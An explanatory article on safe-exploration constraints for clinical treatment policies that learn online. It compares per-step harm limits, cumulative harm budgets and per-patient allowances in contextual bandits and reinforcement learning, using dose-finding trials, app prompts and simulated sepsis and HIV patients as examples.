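# Safe exploration constraints for clinical treatment policies learned online

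## What is a treatment policy that learns online, and what is a per-step safety limit?

A treatment policy is a rule that maps information about a patient to a treatment or a dose, such as a hospital's table for adjusting a blood thinner or the software in an insulin pump. Most policies stay the same until somebody rewrites them. A policy that learns online changes while it is in use. The outcome of each treatment affects what it chooses for the next patient, or for the same patient an hour or a week later. Each treatment decision is a step. Statisticians proposed a method that learns this way for dose-finding trials in 1990. Computer scientists study the same problem as part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions.

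Because the policy learns from the patients it treats, it must sometimes give a treatment whose harm is still uncertain. A per-step safety limit requires that, with high probability, harm stay below a threshold at every decision, including these uncertain ones. It is difficult to meet this limit and still learn.

### Three clinical settings

In a phase I cancer trial, doctors look for the highest dose of a new drug that patients can tolerate. They set in advance a target for the share of patients who may suffer a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose. This target is usually between 20 and 35%. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) explains how a statistical model can pick the doses. Investigators first guess the probability of toxicity at each dose. The model revises all these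 probabilities after each small group of patients, and the next group gets the dose whose probability is closest to the target. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial that used this method for a leukaemia drug. The investigators planned five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day, set a target of 33%, and evaluated 18 patients in groups of three.

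Oralytics is a phone application that prompts people to look after their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt, using data from a connected toothbrush and the app. Every Sunday it refitted a single model to data from everyone enrolled so far, so people who joined late got a policy shaped by earlier participants' data. A badly timed prompt does little damage, though it annoys people, and in time they stop noticing prompts.

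Some devices learn from one patient only. The iLet, an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, starts from the patient's body weight and then keeps adapting its doses. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (Kumar, Aakash et al., 2025) reports that neither patient nor doctor can alter the dosing algorithm. A patient who switches to insulin of double strength must therefore erase everything the pump has learned and then enter half of their real weight, according to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*. Nerve stimulators can learn in a similar way, with electrical settings in place of doses. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a clinical experiment in which researchers first recorded a patient's muscle responses in 132 trials with ordinary settings for spinal cord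 stimulation. An algorithm then proposed each new setting, and the stimulator applied it for 800 milliseconds. The patient and the therapists gave a safety score, which the algorithm used in making its next proposal.

### Why learning needs exploration, and whom it can hurt

None of these policies could learn reliably by always giving the treatment that looks best so far. If the better of two doses happens to go badly in the first patient who gets it, a policy that follows the current averages drops that dose, gathers no more data on it, and never corrects the error. At some steps, a policy therefore has to choose treatments it still has little data on, which is called exploration. Oralytics explores using Thompson sampling. Its model estimates the probability that a prompt would help a participant in the current situation, and the app sends the prompt with roughly that probability. While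 the evidence is weak, the probability stays well away from 0 and 1, so the app keeps trying both sending and not sending prompts.

This does little harm with toothbrushing prompts, but it could have done serious harm in the leukaemia trial. The first three patients took 0.5 mg, and none had a dose-limiting toxicity. The model's estimated probability of toxicity at 6 mg, the top dose, was then 11%. Since that was the closest of the five estimates to 33%, the rule called for a twelvefold increase. The investigators refused on ethical grounds and gave 3 mg. One of the next three patients developed very high blood sugar, fell into a coma, and needed insulin and fluids. Wheeler and colleagues report that the model's estimate for 6 mg was 53% by the end of the trial. That figure depends heavily on the investigators' initial guess of 50%, since nobody ever took the dose. Still, it suggests that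 the rule would have exposed three patients to a roughly 50% risk of toxicity based on an estimate of 11%.

A manual cannot always list the dangerous settings in advance. In brain stimulation, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, and that patients differ in how sensitive they are.

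One way to avoid this is to train the policy on past records or simulated patients. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, computed a drug policy for sepsis from the records of 20,496 intensive care admissions. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training on simulated patients because trial and error early in learning is impractical in a clinic. If developers train a policy this way and then freeze it, the learning puts no patient at risk, and testers can examine one fixed rule before anyone depends on it.

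But old records show only the treatments doctors chose, and a simulator includes only what its builders put into the equations. A frozen policy has very little evidence about doses that doctors rarely gave, and it will never get more. An online learner can correct such gaps, but the evidence it needs comes from treating patients. It is also harder to test beforehand, because the rule that will treat the fiftieth patient does not exist yet when the first one arrives.

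### The contextual bandit

The simplest mathematical model of an online treatment policy is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) calls contextual bandits the most common online learners in trials of digital interventions. The paper presents a trial of app messages for people with high blood pressure who eat too much salt.

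At step $t$ a patient arrives with features $x_t$, such as age, kidney function or last week's brushing. The policy chooses a treatment $a_t$, and two measurements come back:

$$R_t = r(x_t, a_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad C_t = c(x_t, a_t) + \xi_t .$$

$R_t$ is the benefit signal and $C_t$ is the harm signal, for example a toxicity grade. The functions $r$ and $c$ give a treatment's mean benefit and mean harm for patients with given features, and both are unknown at the start. The noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $\xi_t$ have mean zero and represent whatever the features leave out, such as unmeasured physiology and measurement error. Their spread may depend on the dose. Each step reveals only the outcome of the treatment given.

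Proofs require an assumption about the shape of $c$. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) starts with the linear case, $c(x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \mu_* \rangle$, where the vector $\phi(x,a)$ describes the patient and the treatment and $\mu_*$ holds the unknown weights. Expected harm is then a weighted sum of these features. Because the weights are the same for every patient, a result in one patient provides information about new patients and untried treatments. Linearity with shared weights is a large assumption in medicine, and the theorems depend heavily on it.

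A Markov decision process adds a patient state, and the next state depends on the present state, the treatment, and chance. It can therefore represent how a prompt tonight may make tomorrow's prompt less effective. A plain bandit ignores this effect, but Trella and colleagues approximated it by adding an estimate of such later consequences to the benefit signal.

### Regret

Exploration costs benefit as well as safety, and the usual measure of that cost is regret. Let $a_t^*$ be the treatment with the highest mean benefit for patient $t$ among those whose expected harm is no more than the limit $\tau$. Regret after $T$ steps is the benefit lost by comparison:

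$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r(x_t, a_t^*) - r(x_t, a_t) \,\big].$$

The comparison is with safe treatments only, so the policy pays nothing for benefit that it could have had only by breaking the limit.

Suppose a policy learns nothing and gives everybody standard care, while the best safe treatment would do better by 0.1 units per patient on average. The policy's regret is 10 after 100 patients and 1,000 after 10,000. It grows in proportion to the number of patients, $T$, because the average loss per patient stays the same. A policy whose regret equals $\sqrt{T}$ also has a regret of 10 after 100 patients, but after 10,000 its regret is only 100, or 0.01 per patient. Its average regret is $\sqrt{T}/T = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, call a policy "no-regret" when its average regret vanishes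 in this sense.

The label is weaker than it sounds, because the total loss keeps growing and the early patients bear a disproportionate share of it. A trial the size of the leukaemia study is also too small for the average loss to get close to zero. If regret after $T$ patients is $k\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $k$, the average loss after 18 patients is still about a quarter of $k$.

### The per-step limit

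The threshold $\tau$ is in the units of the harm signal, and choosing it is a clinical judgement. If the signal is whether a severe side effect occurred, expected harm is the probability of that side effect, and $\tau$ might be 0.33. A per-step limit is a maximum, whereas the leukaemia trial's 33% was a target that the rule could approach from either side. The dose that the investigators finally recommended had an estimated probability of 36%. A per-step limit also differs from a harm budget, which caps a sum or an average over many steps and so allows low harm at some steps to offset high harm at others.

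"Harm stays below $\tau$" can mean two things. On the first reading it concerns expected harm, the mean for patients like this one on this treatment. Pacchiano and colleagues require

$$P\big(c(x_t, a_t) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The other reading concerns realized harm, what actually happens to the patient. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, ask that at each step

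$$P\big(C_t \le \tau \mid \text{history}\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The two readings can give different results for the same dose. Suppose a dose has a mean toxicity grade of 1.5, with one patient in five reaching grade 3 and the rest staying at grade 2 or lower. With $\tau = 2$, the dose passes under the first reading but fails under the second for every $\delta$ below 0.2.

In both formulas, $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the clinicians are willing to accept, but the source of randomness differs. In the expected-harm formula, it is the data from which the policy learned, since expected harm is a fixed number for a given patient and treatment. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the whole trial were repeated many times, then in at least 95% of the runs every treatment the policy chose would have expected harm of at most $\tau$. In the remaining runs, misleading early results may lead it to choose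 a treatment above the limit at least once. In the realized-harm formula, $\delta$ covers the randomness in the current patient's outcome. Even if the policy's estimate of $c$ were exact, up to 5% of patients could suffer harm above $\tau$. Dragazis and Pacchiano use a second number, $\delta'$, for the risk that the estimate of $c$ is wrong. The chance that at least one of these two failures occurs at a given step is at most $\delta + \delta'$.

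The meaning of $\delta$ also depends on whether it covers one step or all of them. The first formula above has "for every $t$" inside the probability, so its 5% applies to the entire trial. Khezeli and Bitar, who set a minimum on expected benefit where others limit harm, state their requirement one stage at a time. The difference is large over many steps. An Oralytics participant faced 140 decisions. If each carried an independent 5% risk of breaking some limit, the expected number of breaches would be seven, and the chance of none would be below one in a thousand. To keep the risk over all 140 steps to 5%, a designer could allow each step about 0.04%.

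### What makes the limit hard to keep

The limit applies from the first step, when there are no data. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume a baseline treatment, such as standard care, that doctors already know satisfies the limit. To improve on this baseline, the policy has to try other treatments, any of which might lie above $\tau$. Data accumulate slowly. After all 18 patients in the leukaemia trial, the 95% interval for the probability of toxicity at the recommended dose still ran from 15.8 to 58.6%. The policy may also have to choose a treatment for the next patient while the harm to the last one is still unclear. In the same trial, one form of bone marrow failure counted as a dose-limiting toxicity only once it had lasted 40 days.

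Changing a treatment can itself do harm, which raises the question of how often a policy may revise its choice. When the policy treats the same patient repeatedly, a dose that is safe today could also leave the patient in a state where no dose is safe tomorrow. The safety margin is the difference between the limit $\tau$ and the harm of the baseline treatment, which is standard care. If that margin is small, there may be no other treatment the policy is allowed to try.

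## How does a per-step limit differ from a cumulative harm budget?

A cumulative harm budget gives a policy more room to explore than a per-step limit does, because low harm in some patients can offset a risky treatment in another. Researchers have defined such budgets in several ways, which differ in what counts toward the total and when the total must be within budget.

### Knapsacks, long-term constraints and conservative bandits

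Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced the strictest version in *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013). The policy starts with a fixed stock of some resource, each treatment uses up a random amount of it, and the run ends when the stock is gone. If the resource is harm, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \le B .$$

A cumulative budget of $B = \tau T$ caps average harm at $\tau$. Because the budget counts realized harm, which clinicians can observe, a policy can stay within it with certainty, even without any information about the harm function $c$. If each step adds at most 1 to the total, the policy can check before each treatment that at least 1 unit of the budget remains, and stop otherwise. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) uses a check of this kind and never exceeds the observed budget. Counting past harm cannot guarantee a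 per-step limit, because that limit applies to a patient whose outcome nobody has seen yet.

In the knapsack model, a policy can stop with little loss because it can choose a "null arm", an option with no benefit and no harm. Medicine rarely has such an option, because standard care also does some harm. A policy that must treat every patient therefore has to save part of its harm budget for later patients.

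In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023), a step can also put something back into the stock. Long-term constraints work in a similar way. They measure the harm of each step relative to the limit and require that the differences add up to little:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, c(x_t, a_t) - \tau \,\big] \le V(T), \qquad \frac{V(T)}{T} \to 0 .$$

Under a cumulative budget with $\tau = 0.3$, a patient on a treatment with expected harm 0.1 is 0.2 below $\tau$, which offsets another patient on a treatment with expected harm 0.5. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang began this line of work in 2012. For constraints known in advance, they proved that an algorithm can keep regret from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and the summed violation from growing faster than $T^{3/4}$.

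Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, study the harder case in which harm is unknown and patients may arrive in any order. Both quantities then grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ if the comparison policy never gives a treatment that could break the limit, and as $T^{3/4}$ if it complies only on average. For 1,000 patients, ignoring constants, these are about 32 and 178. Their algorithm keeps treating patients after the budget runs out. For a budget $B$, their bound on total harm is on the order of $\sqrt{T} + B \log T$, which allows a total well above $B$.

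Conservative bandits put the cumulative requirement on benefit. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, require the policy's total expected benefit to stay above a fixed fraction of what the baseline treatment $b_i$ would have achieved:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(x_i, a_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r(x_i, b_i) \qquad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T .$$

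Because this constraint must hold after every patient, the policy cannot begin with a run of failed experiments and make up for them later. It must first build up enough expected benefit from standard care to offset a possible failure. If standard care has an expected benefit of 0.5 per patient, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a new treatment might do no good at all, the policy may try the new treatment on the tenth patient after giving the first nine standard care. Those nine have a total expected benefit of 4.5, which is exactly 90% of the 5 expected if all ten had received standard care.

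The algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues automates this bookkeeping. At each step it picks the treatment with the highest plausible benefit, then calculates the lowest total benefit consistent with the data if the patient gets it. If that total meets the requirement, the patient gets the treatment, and otherwise the patient gets the baseline. The number of times the algorithm falls back on the baseline has a bound that does not grow with $T$, so the total benefit lost to caution stays bounded however long the policy runs. Because the requirement applies only to total benefit, it does not protect the tenth patient, who may get nothing from the new treatment.

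### An example with two treatments

Suppose 1,000 similar patients need treatment. Treatment A helps 50% of those who take it and harms 10%. Treatment B helps 80% and harms 50%. Assume for now that the clinicians know these rates.

If a cumulative budget caps average harm at 0.3, the share $s$ of patients who get B must satisfy $0.1(1-s) + 0.5s \le 0.3$, so $s$ can be at most 0.5. With 500 patients on each treatment, we expect $250 + 400 = 650$ patients to benefit and $50 + 250 = 300$ to be harmed. A per-step limit of 0.3 rules out B, so all 1,000 patients get A, and we expect 500 to benefit and 100 to be harmed. The budget therefore leads to 150 more patients helped and 200 more harmed than the per-step limit.

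A cumulative harm budget benefits more patients than a per-step limit only if the policy plans ahead. A policy that gives everyone treatment B until 300 harms have occurred will use up the budget after about 600 patients. The other 400 cannot be given treatment A either, because it also does harm. Only 480 of the 1,000 patients benefit, fewer than if everyone had taken A.

The two rules differ more when clinicians can distinguish low-risk patients from high-risk ones. Suppose B's 50% harm rate is the average of 20% in one group and 80% in another of equal size, and all other rates are the same in both groups. The per-step limit now allows B for the low-risk group, so 650 patients benefit and 150 are harmed. Under the budget in the original example, the same number benefited but twice as many were harmed.

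A budget of 300 harms allows more than this. Its best use is to give B to all 500 low-risk patients and, with the remainder, to about 214 high-risk patients. The number who benefit rises to about 714, but each of those 214 high-risk patients faces an 80% risk of harm.

### The best policy under a budget keeps using the unsafe treatment

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) considers a more extreme pair of treatments. One has benefit 0.5 and no harm, while the other always helps and always harms. If average harm may be at most $\tau$, the best policy gives the harmful treatment to $\tau T$ of the $T$ patients, even when all the rates are known. A learning algorithm has low regret only if it comes close to that policy, so it must also give the harmful treatment to a fixed share of patients. Under a harm budget, the algorithm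 should therefore keep using the harmful treatment even as evidence builds up, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it would use a bad treatment less and less.

Chen and colleagues find the same flaw in some limits that apply at every step. An algorithm that Pacchiano and others published in 2021 limits expected harm averaged over the policy's random choice of treatment. In the two-treatment example, a fair coin toss between A and B gives each patient an expected harm of 0.3 before the toss. Every step meets the limit, but about 500 patients still receive B. A limit on $c(x_t, a_t)$ prevents this because it applies to the treatment the patient actually gets.

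An algorithm can use an unsafe treatment often even when mixing treatments brings no advantage. Chen and colleagues simulated 50,000 steps with four treatments and a harm limit of 0.5. The best safe treatment had benefit 0.6 and harm 0.5, and the only unsafe one had the same benefit but harm 0.6. Their own algorithm used the unsafe treatment about 550 times. The 2021 algorithm and the one Agrawal and Devanur proposed in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks* (2014) each used it at least 8,000 times. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the many possible mixtures of treatments the two older algorithms have to explore.

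Other simulations used response and infection rates from a phase 2 trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug. At 75 mg, 46.9% of patients responded and 18.4% had infections. At 300 mg, 53.7% responded and 29.3% had infections. If each dose's infection rate must stay within 21%, 75 mg is the best safe dose. If the 21% limit applied only to the average across patients, the best policy would give 300 mg to about 24% of them. Per 1,000 patients, this would produce 16 more responses and 26 more infections than giving everyone 75 mg.

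Chen and colleagues do not enforce a strict per-step limit themselves. They change the definition of regret to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big\{\, r^* - r(a_t),\; c(a_t) - \tau \,\big\},$$

where $r^*$ is the benefit of the best safe treatment. An unsafe treatment always adds to this sum, however beneficial it is. Their algorithm still gives unsafe treatments while it is learning, but the expected number grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

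### Why a budget is easier to meet while learning

When harm rates are unknown, a budget has a further advantage, which Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, state as a theorem. Write $f^*(a,x) = c(x,a) - \tau$ for the amount by which expected harm exceeds the limit. At each step the data leave a confidence set $\mathcal{F}_t$ of functions that could still be $f^*$. Sridharan and Yoo use it to define two sets of treatments:

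$$O_t = \{a : \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a,x_t) \le 0\}, \qquad P_t = \{a : \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a,x_t) \le 0\}.$$

The optimistic set $O_t$ contains every treatment that might be within the limit, while the pessimistic set $P_t$ contains only those that are within it under every remaining possibility. If a treatment's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, the treatment belongs to $O_t$ but not to $P_t$.

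Under a per-step limit, the policy has to choose from $P_t$. Lemma 4.4 of Sridharan and Yoo shows that a policy with a long-term constraint can choose from $O_t$. It may use any online learning method that has low regret on the sets it receives. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, its regret is then no more than the bound for that method, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^*(a_t, x_t) \;\le\; \inf_{\epsilon > 0} \left\{ \epsilon T + \frac{20\, \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OR}}\; \mathcal{E}(\epsilon)}{\epsilon} \right\}.$$

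Here $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OR}}$ bounds the summed squared error of the harm predictions. The eluder dimension $\mathcal{E}(\epsilon)$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of patient-treatment pairs in which each result could still differ by more than $\epsilon$ from what the earlier ones suggested. If harm is linear in the features, both quantities grow logarithmically, so the whole bound grows about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ and the average violation per patient shrinks towards zero.

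A treatment in $O_t$ is within the limit according to at least one function in the confidence set, and with high probability the set also contains the true function. The true harm can therefore exceed the limit by no more than the gap between the highest and lowest harm that the set allows for this treatment. Large violations can happen only while the policy is very uncertain about a treatment, and giving the treatment produces data that reduce the uncertainty. The lemma adds up signed differences, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones, but this argument bounds the excesses even without that offset.

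Suppose treatment B's true harm rate is 0.5, but nobody knows this, and the limit is 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 46 patients are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. The policy would therefore rule B out after roughly that many patients, or somewhat more if it checks after each one. About 23 of the 46 would come to harm, compared with about 5 if they had taken A. The 23 harms exceed the limit by about 9 in total, which averages less than 0.01 per patient over a run of 1,000.

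After that, the policy in Lemma 4.4 permanently stops using B, because Sridharan and Yoo measure its regret against the best treatment that complies at every step. A knapsack policy would keep giving B to half the patients. While learning, though, it can be optimistic in the same way. The algorithm in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) plans each step using the highest plausible benefit and the lowest plausible consumption.

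A policy under a per-step limit cannot give B to those 46 patients. It has to learn about B from data on treatments already in $P_t$, and Sridharan and Yoo prove that in some problems no amount of that data is enough.

### An allowance for each patient

A per-episode rule falls between the two extremes, letting the policy explore a little on every patient but not a lot on any one. An episode is one complete run of decisions, such as one patient's course of treatment. The saving strategy of conservative bandits does not work under this rule. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that most conservative methods use the baseline early to build up a surplus and draw on it later, which becomes infeasible when each episode has to comply separately.

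Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give each patient an exploration allowance $\eta$. Before each new patient, their algorithm computes a cautious policy from all the data so far. For patient $k$ in state $s_{k,h}$ at decision $h$, let $V_h$ be the expected future benefit of following this cautious policy. Let $Q_h$ be the expected future benefit if the patient gets treatment $a_{k,h}$ now and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every patient must satisfy

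$$\sum_{h=1}^{t} \max\big\{\, V_h(s_{k,h}) - Q_h(s_{k,h}, a_{k,h}),\; 0 \,\big\} \le \eta \qquad \text{at every decision } t .$$

The maximum with zero means that a good decision cannot cancel a bad one, even within the same patient. The standard also rises over time, because once the data show that a treatment works well, the policy must give it or something only slightly worse. However, the rule limits lost benefit relative to current knowledge and sets no fixed ceiling on harm.

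For each patient, the algorithm explores until its estimate of the sum passes $\eta/2$, then switches to the cautious policy and records the state where it stopped exploring. The next patient gets the cautious policy until they reach that state, and exploration resumes from there, so one full course of exploration combines data from several patients. If the algorithm always started exploring at the first decision, it would learn nothing about conditions that appear late in treatment. Xu and colleagues prove that regret still grows only as the square root of the number of patients.

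The proofs make two assumptions that are hard to accept in medicine. The first is that no single decision can harm a patient by more than $\eta/2$, which excludes any treatment that can do serious damage in one dose. The second is that, under any policy, a patient can get from any state to any other in at most half an episode on average, which is false if patients can die or suffer permanent organ damage.

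Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated sepsis patients. The simulator, built from intensive care records, had 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor (drugs that raise blood pressure) doses. The algorithm made 20 decisions for each patient, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death. It started with 500 randomly generated past episodes and then treated 50,000 patients, with allowances between 0.078 and 0.119. Xu and colleagues averaged the results over at least four runs for each allowance.

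The new algorithm's regret levelled off at a rate similar to that of an unconstrained algorithm and an earlier conservative one, both of which broke the per-patient rule far more often. But the new algorithm kept the rule only "most of the time", whereas the theorem guarantees with high probability that the rule holds for every patient. A likely cause is failure of the assumption about single decisions, which, with these allowances, requires that no choice among the 25 dose combinations lower a patient's reward by more than about 0.06. The assumption about reaching every state certainly fails here, since a patient who passes through at most 20 states cannot reach each of 750 within ten decisions on average. The regret theorem therefore does not apply to this simulation.

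The HIV simulation had six continuous measurements per patient and four treatment options, since each of two drug types could be on or off. The policy chose an option every five days for 1,000 days, or 200 decisions per patient. It began with 10,000 randomly collected samples and then treated 1,000 patients. Because the states were continuous, Xu and colleagues used neural networks, and their proofs do not extend to this version.

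The highest discounted returns were 3.84, 3.72 and 3.78 million with allowances of 40, 60 and 100, respectively. Ordinary Q-learning, which explores without any limit, reached 3.82 million, and a cautious method that by definition always satisfies the rule reached 3.75 million. The reported uncertainties range from 0.03 to 0.09 million, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The constrained algorithm broke the rule much less often than Q-learning, and its returns were little or no lower. There is only weak evidence that the constrained algorithm's exploration improved on the cautious method. The highest return is also a poor measure of how patients fared during learning.

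### Who bears the harm

In the two-treatment example, the budget helps 150 more people than the per-step limit and harms 200 more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the benefit and the harm. If B saves lives and the harm is a week of nausea, withholding B from everybody would be hard to defend. But a supporter of per-step limits can reply that in that case the clinicians set $\tau$ too low. At $\tau = 0.5$, every patient may have B.

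The more basic objection to a budget is that it treats similar people differently. All 1,000 patients are alike, yet the half on B face a 50% risk and the half on A face a 10% risk. The lower risk on A does nothing for the patients on B, whereas a company that loses money on one customer can recover it from another because both the loss and the gain are its own. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that, in a clinical trial, it does no good to alternate between an ineffective placebo and an effective but harmful dose.

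Offsetting harm across steps makes more sense when all the steps concern the same person. If the toothbrushing app annoys a participant on Monday and leaves them alone on Tuesday, the weekly total is a reasonable measure of the burden. Even then, a budget suits only harms that wear off, because a week of perfect glucose readings does not make up for brain damage from an episode of severe hypoglycemia.

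The rules also differ in what a doctor can tell a patient who is deciding whether to take part. Under a per-step limit of 0.3, the doctor can say that this patient's expected risk is at most 30%, apart from the small chance $\delta$ that the method fails. Under a budget, the 30% limit applies to the group as a whole, and the patient's own risk may be 10% or 50%, depending on when they arrive or on a random draw. A random draw at least gives everyone the same chance of each treatment.

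Another objection to a per-step limit is that it can override patients' informed consent. Some patients, fully informed about B, would accept a 50% risk of harm for an 80% chance of benefit. A trial could offer B only to volunteers, but this works less well early on, when nobody can tell them what the risk is.

The best argument for allowing some excess harm during learning is the benefit to later patients. Suppose B's true harm rate is 0.25, which is within the limit of 0.3, but nobody knows this and the policy is not allowed to try B to find out. Each later patient then loses 0.3 in expected benefit, so among 10,000 patients, 3,000 fewer benefit than would have with B. If B's rate turns out to be 0.5 instead, testing it causes about 18 extra harms among 46 patients. These patients take the risk largely for the sake of others, so their consent matters most. The calculation also assumes that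 clinicians will use what the policy has learned and have no gentler way to study B, such as starting with a lower dose.

A conservative constraint mainly protects the institution. Kazerouni and colleagues motivate theirs with a manager who would shut the algorithm down if it lost too much compared with the company's current strategy. A hospital could use the same rule to ensure that its patients as a group never fall far behind standard care, but it could not promise this to any one patient. The allowance of Xu and colleagues comes closer to such a promise because it spreads the harm from learning over many people and caps each person's expected share. Someone still has to decide how large a share is acceptable.

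A trial can also combine a ceiling on each patient's risk with a lower cap on the average risk. With a ceiling of 0.5 and an average cap of 0.3, the 214 high-risk patients could not get B. In the original example, where B carries the same 50% risk for everyone, 500 patients would still get it.

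## How can an algorithm stay within the limit at every step while it learns?

An algorithm can stay within the limit at every step by giving only treatments that would be safe even if harm were as high as the data still allow. Among those, it picks the one whose benefit could plausibly be highest. LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), the main algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, works this way. They proved that it stays within the limit and that its regret grows slowly. It limits only expected harm, not the realized harm that Dragazis and Pacchiano restrict.

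### The optimistic-pessimistic rule

LC-LUCB uses the linear model described earlier, in which $d$ numbers, $z = \phi(x_t, a)$, describe each option $a$ for patient $t$. Expected harm is $\langle z, \mu_* \rangle$ and expected benefit is $\langle z, \theta_* \rangle$, both between 0 and 1. The weights $\mu_*$ and $\theta_*$ are unknown. The clinicians know the baseline treatment $z_0$ has benefit $r_0$ and harm $c_0$, which is below $\tau$.

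Before each patient, the algorithm estimates the benefit weights by least squares from all earlier patients:

$$\hat\theta_t = \Sigma_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} R_s z_s, \qquad \Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} z_s z_s^\top .$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable while there is little data. To estimate harm, the algorithm also uses the baseline's known harm, $c_0$. It splits every option into a multiple of the baseline and a remainder, $z = \kappa z_0 + z^{\perp}$, subtracts the known part $\kappa c_0$ from the harm score, and fits weights $\hat\mu_t$ to the rest. It therefore has to learn only the part of a treatment's harm that can't be calculated from the known harm of standard care.

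The estimates may be wrong, so the algorithm surrounds each with a confidence set of possible weights. For benefit, the set is

$$\big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{\Sigma_t} \le \beta_t \big\}, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma \sqrt{d \log \frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S .$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the scores, $L$ is the maximum length of $z$, and $S$ is a known upper bound on the length of the weight vectors. The notation $\|v\|_{\Sigma}$ means $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$, a length that gives errors more weight in directions with more data. The set for harm has the same form, with $d-1$ in place of $d$ because the harm along the baseline is already known.

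Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a set of this kind contains the true weights at every step. An ordinary 95% interval would not be enough, because the policy is updated after every patient and switches to a new treatment as soon as the interval allows it. It therefore tends to switch just when chance has made the harm estimate too low. The logarithm in $\beta_t$ widens the set enough to cover every update.

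The algorithm then calculates the highest harm that each option could have under any weights in the harm set:

$$\tilde c_t(z) = \kappa c_0 + \langle z^{\perp}, \hat\mu_t \rangle + \alpha_c\, \beta_t\, \|z^{\perp}\|_{(\Sigma_t^{\perp})^{-1}} .$$

The last term is large when earlier patients received few options similar to $z$. The matrix $\Sigma_t^{\perp}$ is the counterpart of $\Sigma_t$ for the remainders $z^{\perp}$, $\beta_t$ is the version for $d-1$ features, and $\alpha_c \ge 1$ is a scaling factor. The options with $\tilde c_t(z) \le \tau$ form the certified safe set, which corresponds to the pessimistic set $P_t$ of Sridharan and Yoo. The baseline has zero remainder and $\tilde c_t(z_0) = c_0$, so the set always contains standard care.

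From the certified safe set, the patient gets the option with the highest plausible benefit,

$$\tilde r_t(z) = \langle z, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \alpha_r\, \beta_t\, \|z\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} .$$

As long as the harm set contains the true weights, $\tilde c_t(z)$ is at least the true expected harm, so every certified treatment is within the limit. The choice among certified treatments affects only how much patients benefit and how fast the policy learns.

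Suppose a treatment can vary continuously between standard care and a full dose of something new. The plausible benefit $\tilde r_t$ is a convex function of the dose, so within the certified range it is highest at one of the two ends. LC-LUCB therefore gives either standard care or the highest certified dose. The computation is easy because the algorithm compares only two points per treatment. With more complicated sets of treatments, the search for the best option can become too slow to be practical.

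### Why the algorithm exaggerates possible benefit

LC-LUCB sets $\alpha_c = 1$ but makes $\alpha_r$ larger, often much larger. In an ordinary bandit problem, the algorithm may choose any treatment, so the highest plausible benefit among its options is at least as high as the true benefit of the best treatment. If it picks the treatment with that highest value and the choice is poor, the algorithm corrects the overestimate as it collects data. This reasoning can fail under a per-step limit because the best safe treatment may not be in the certified safe set yet.

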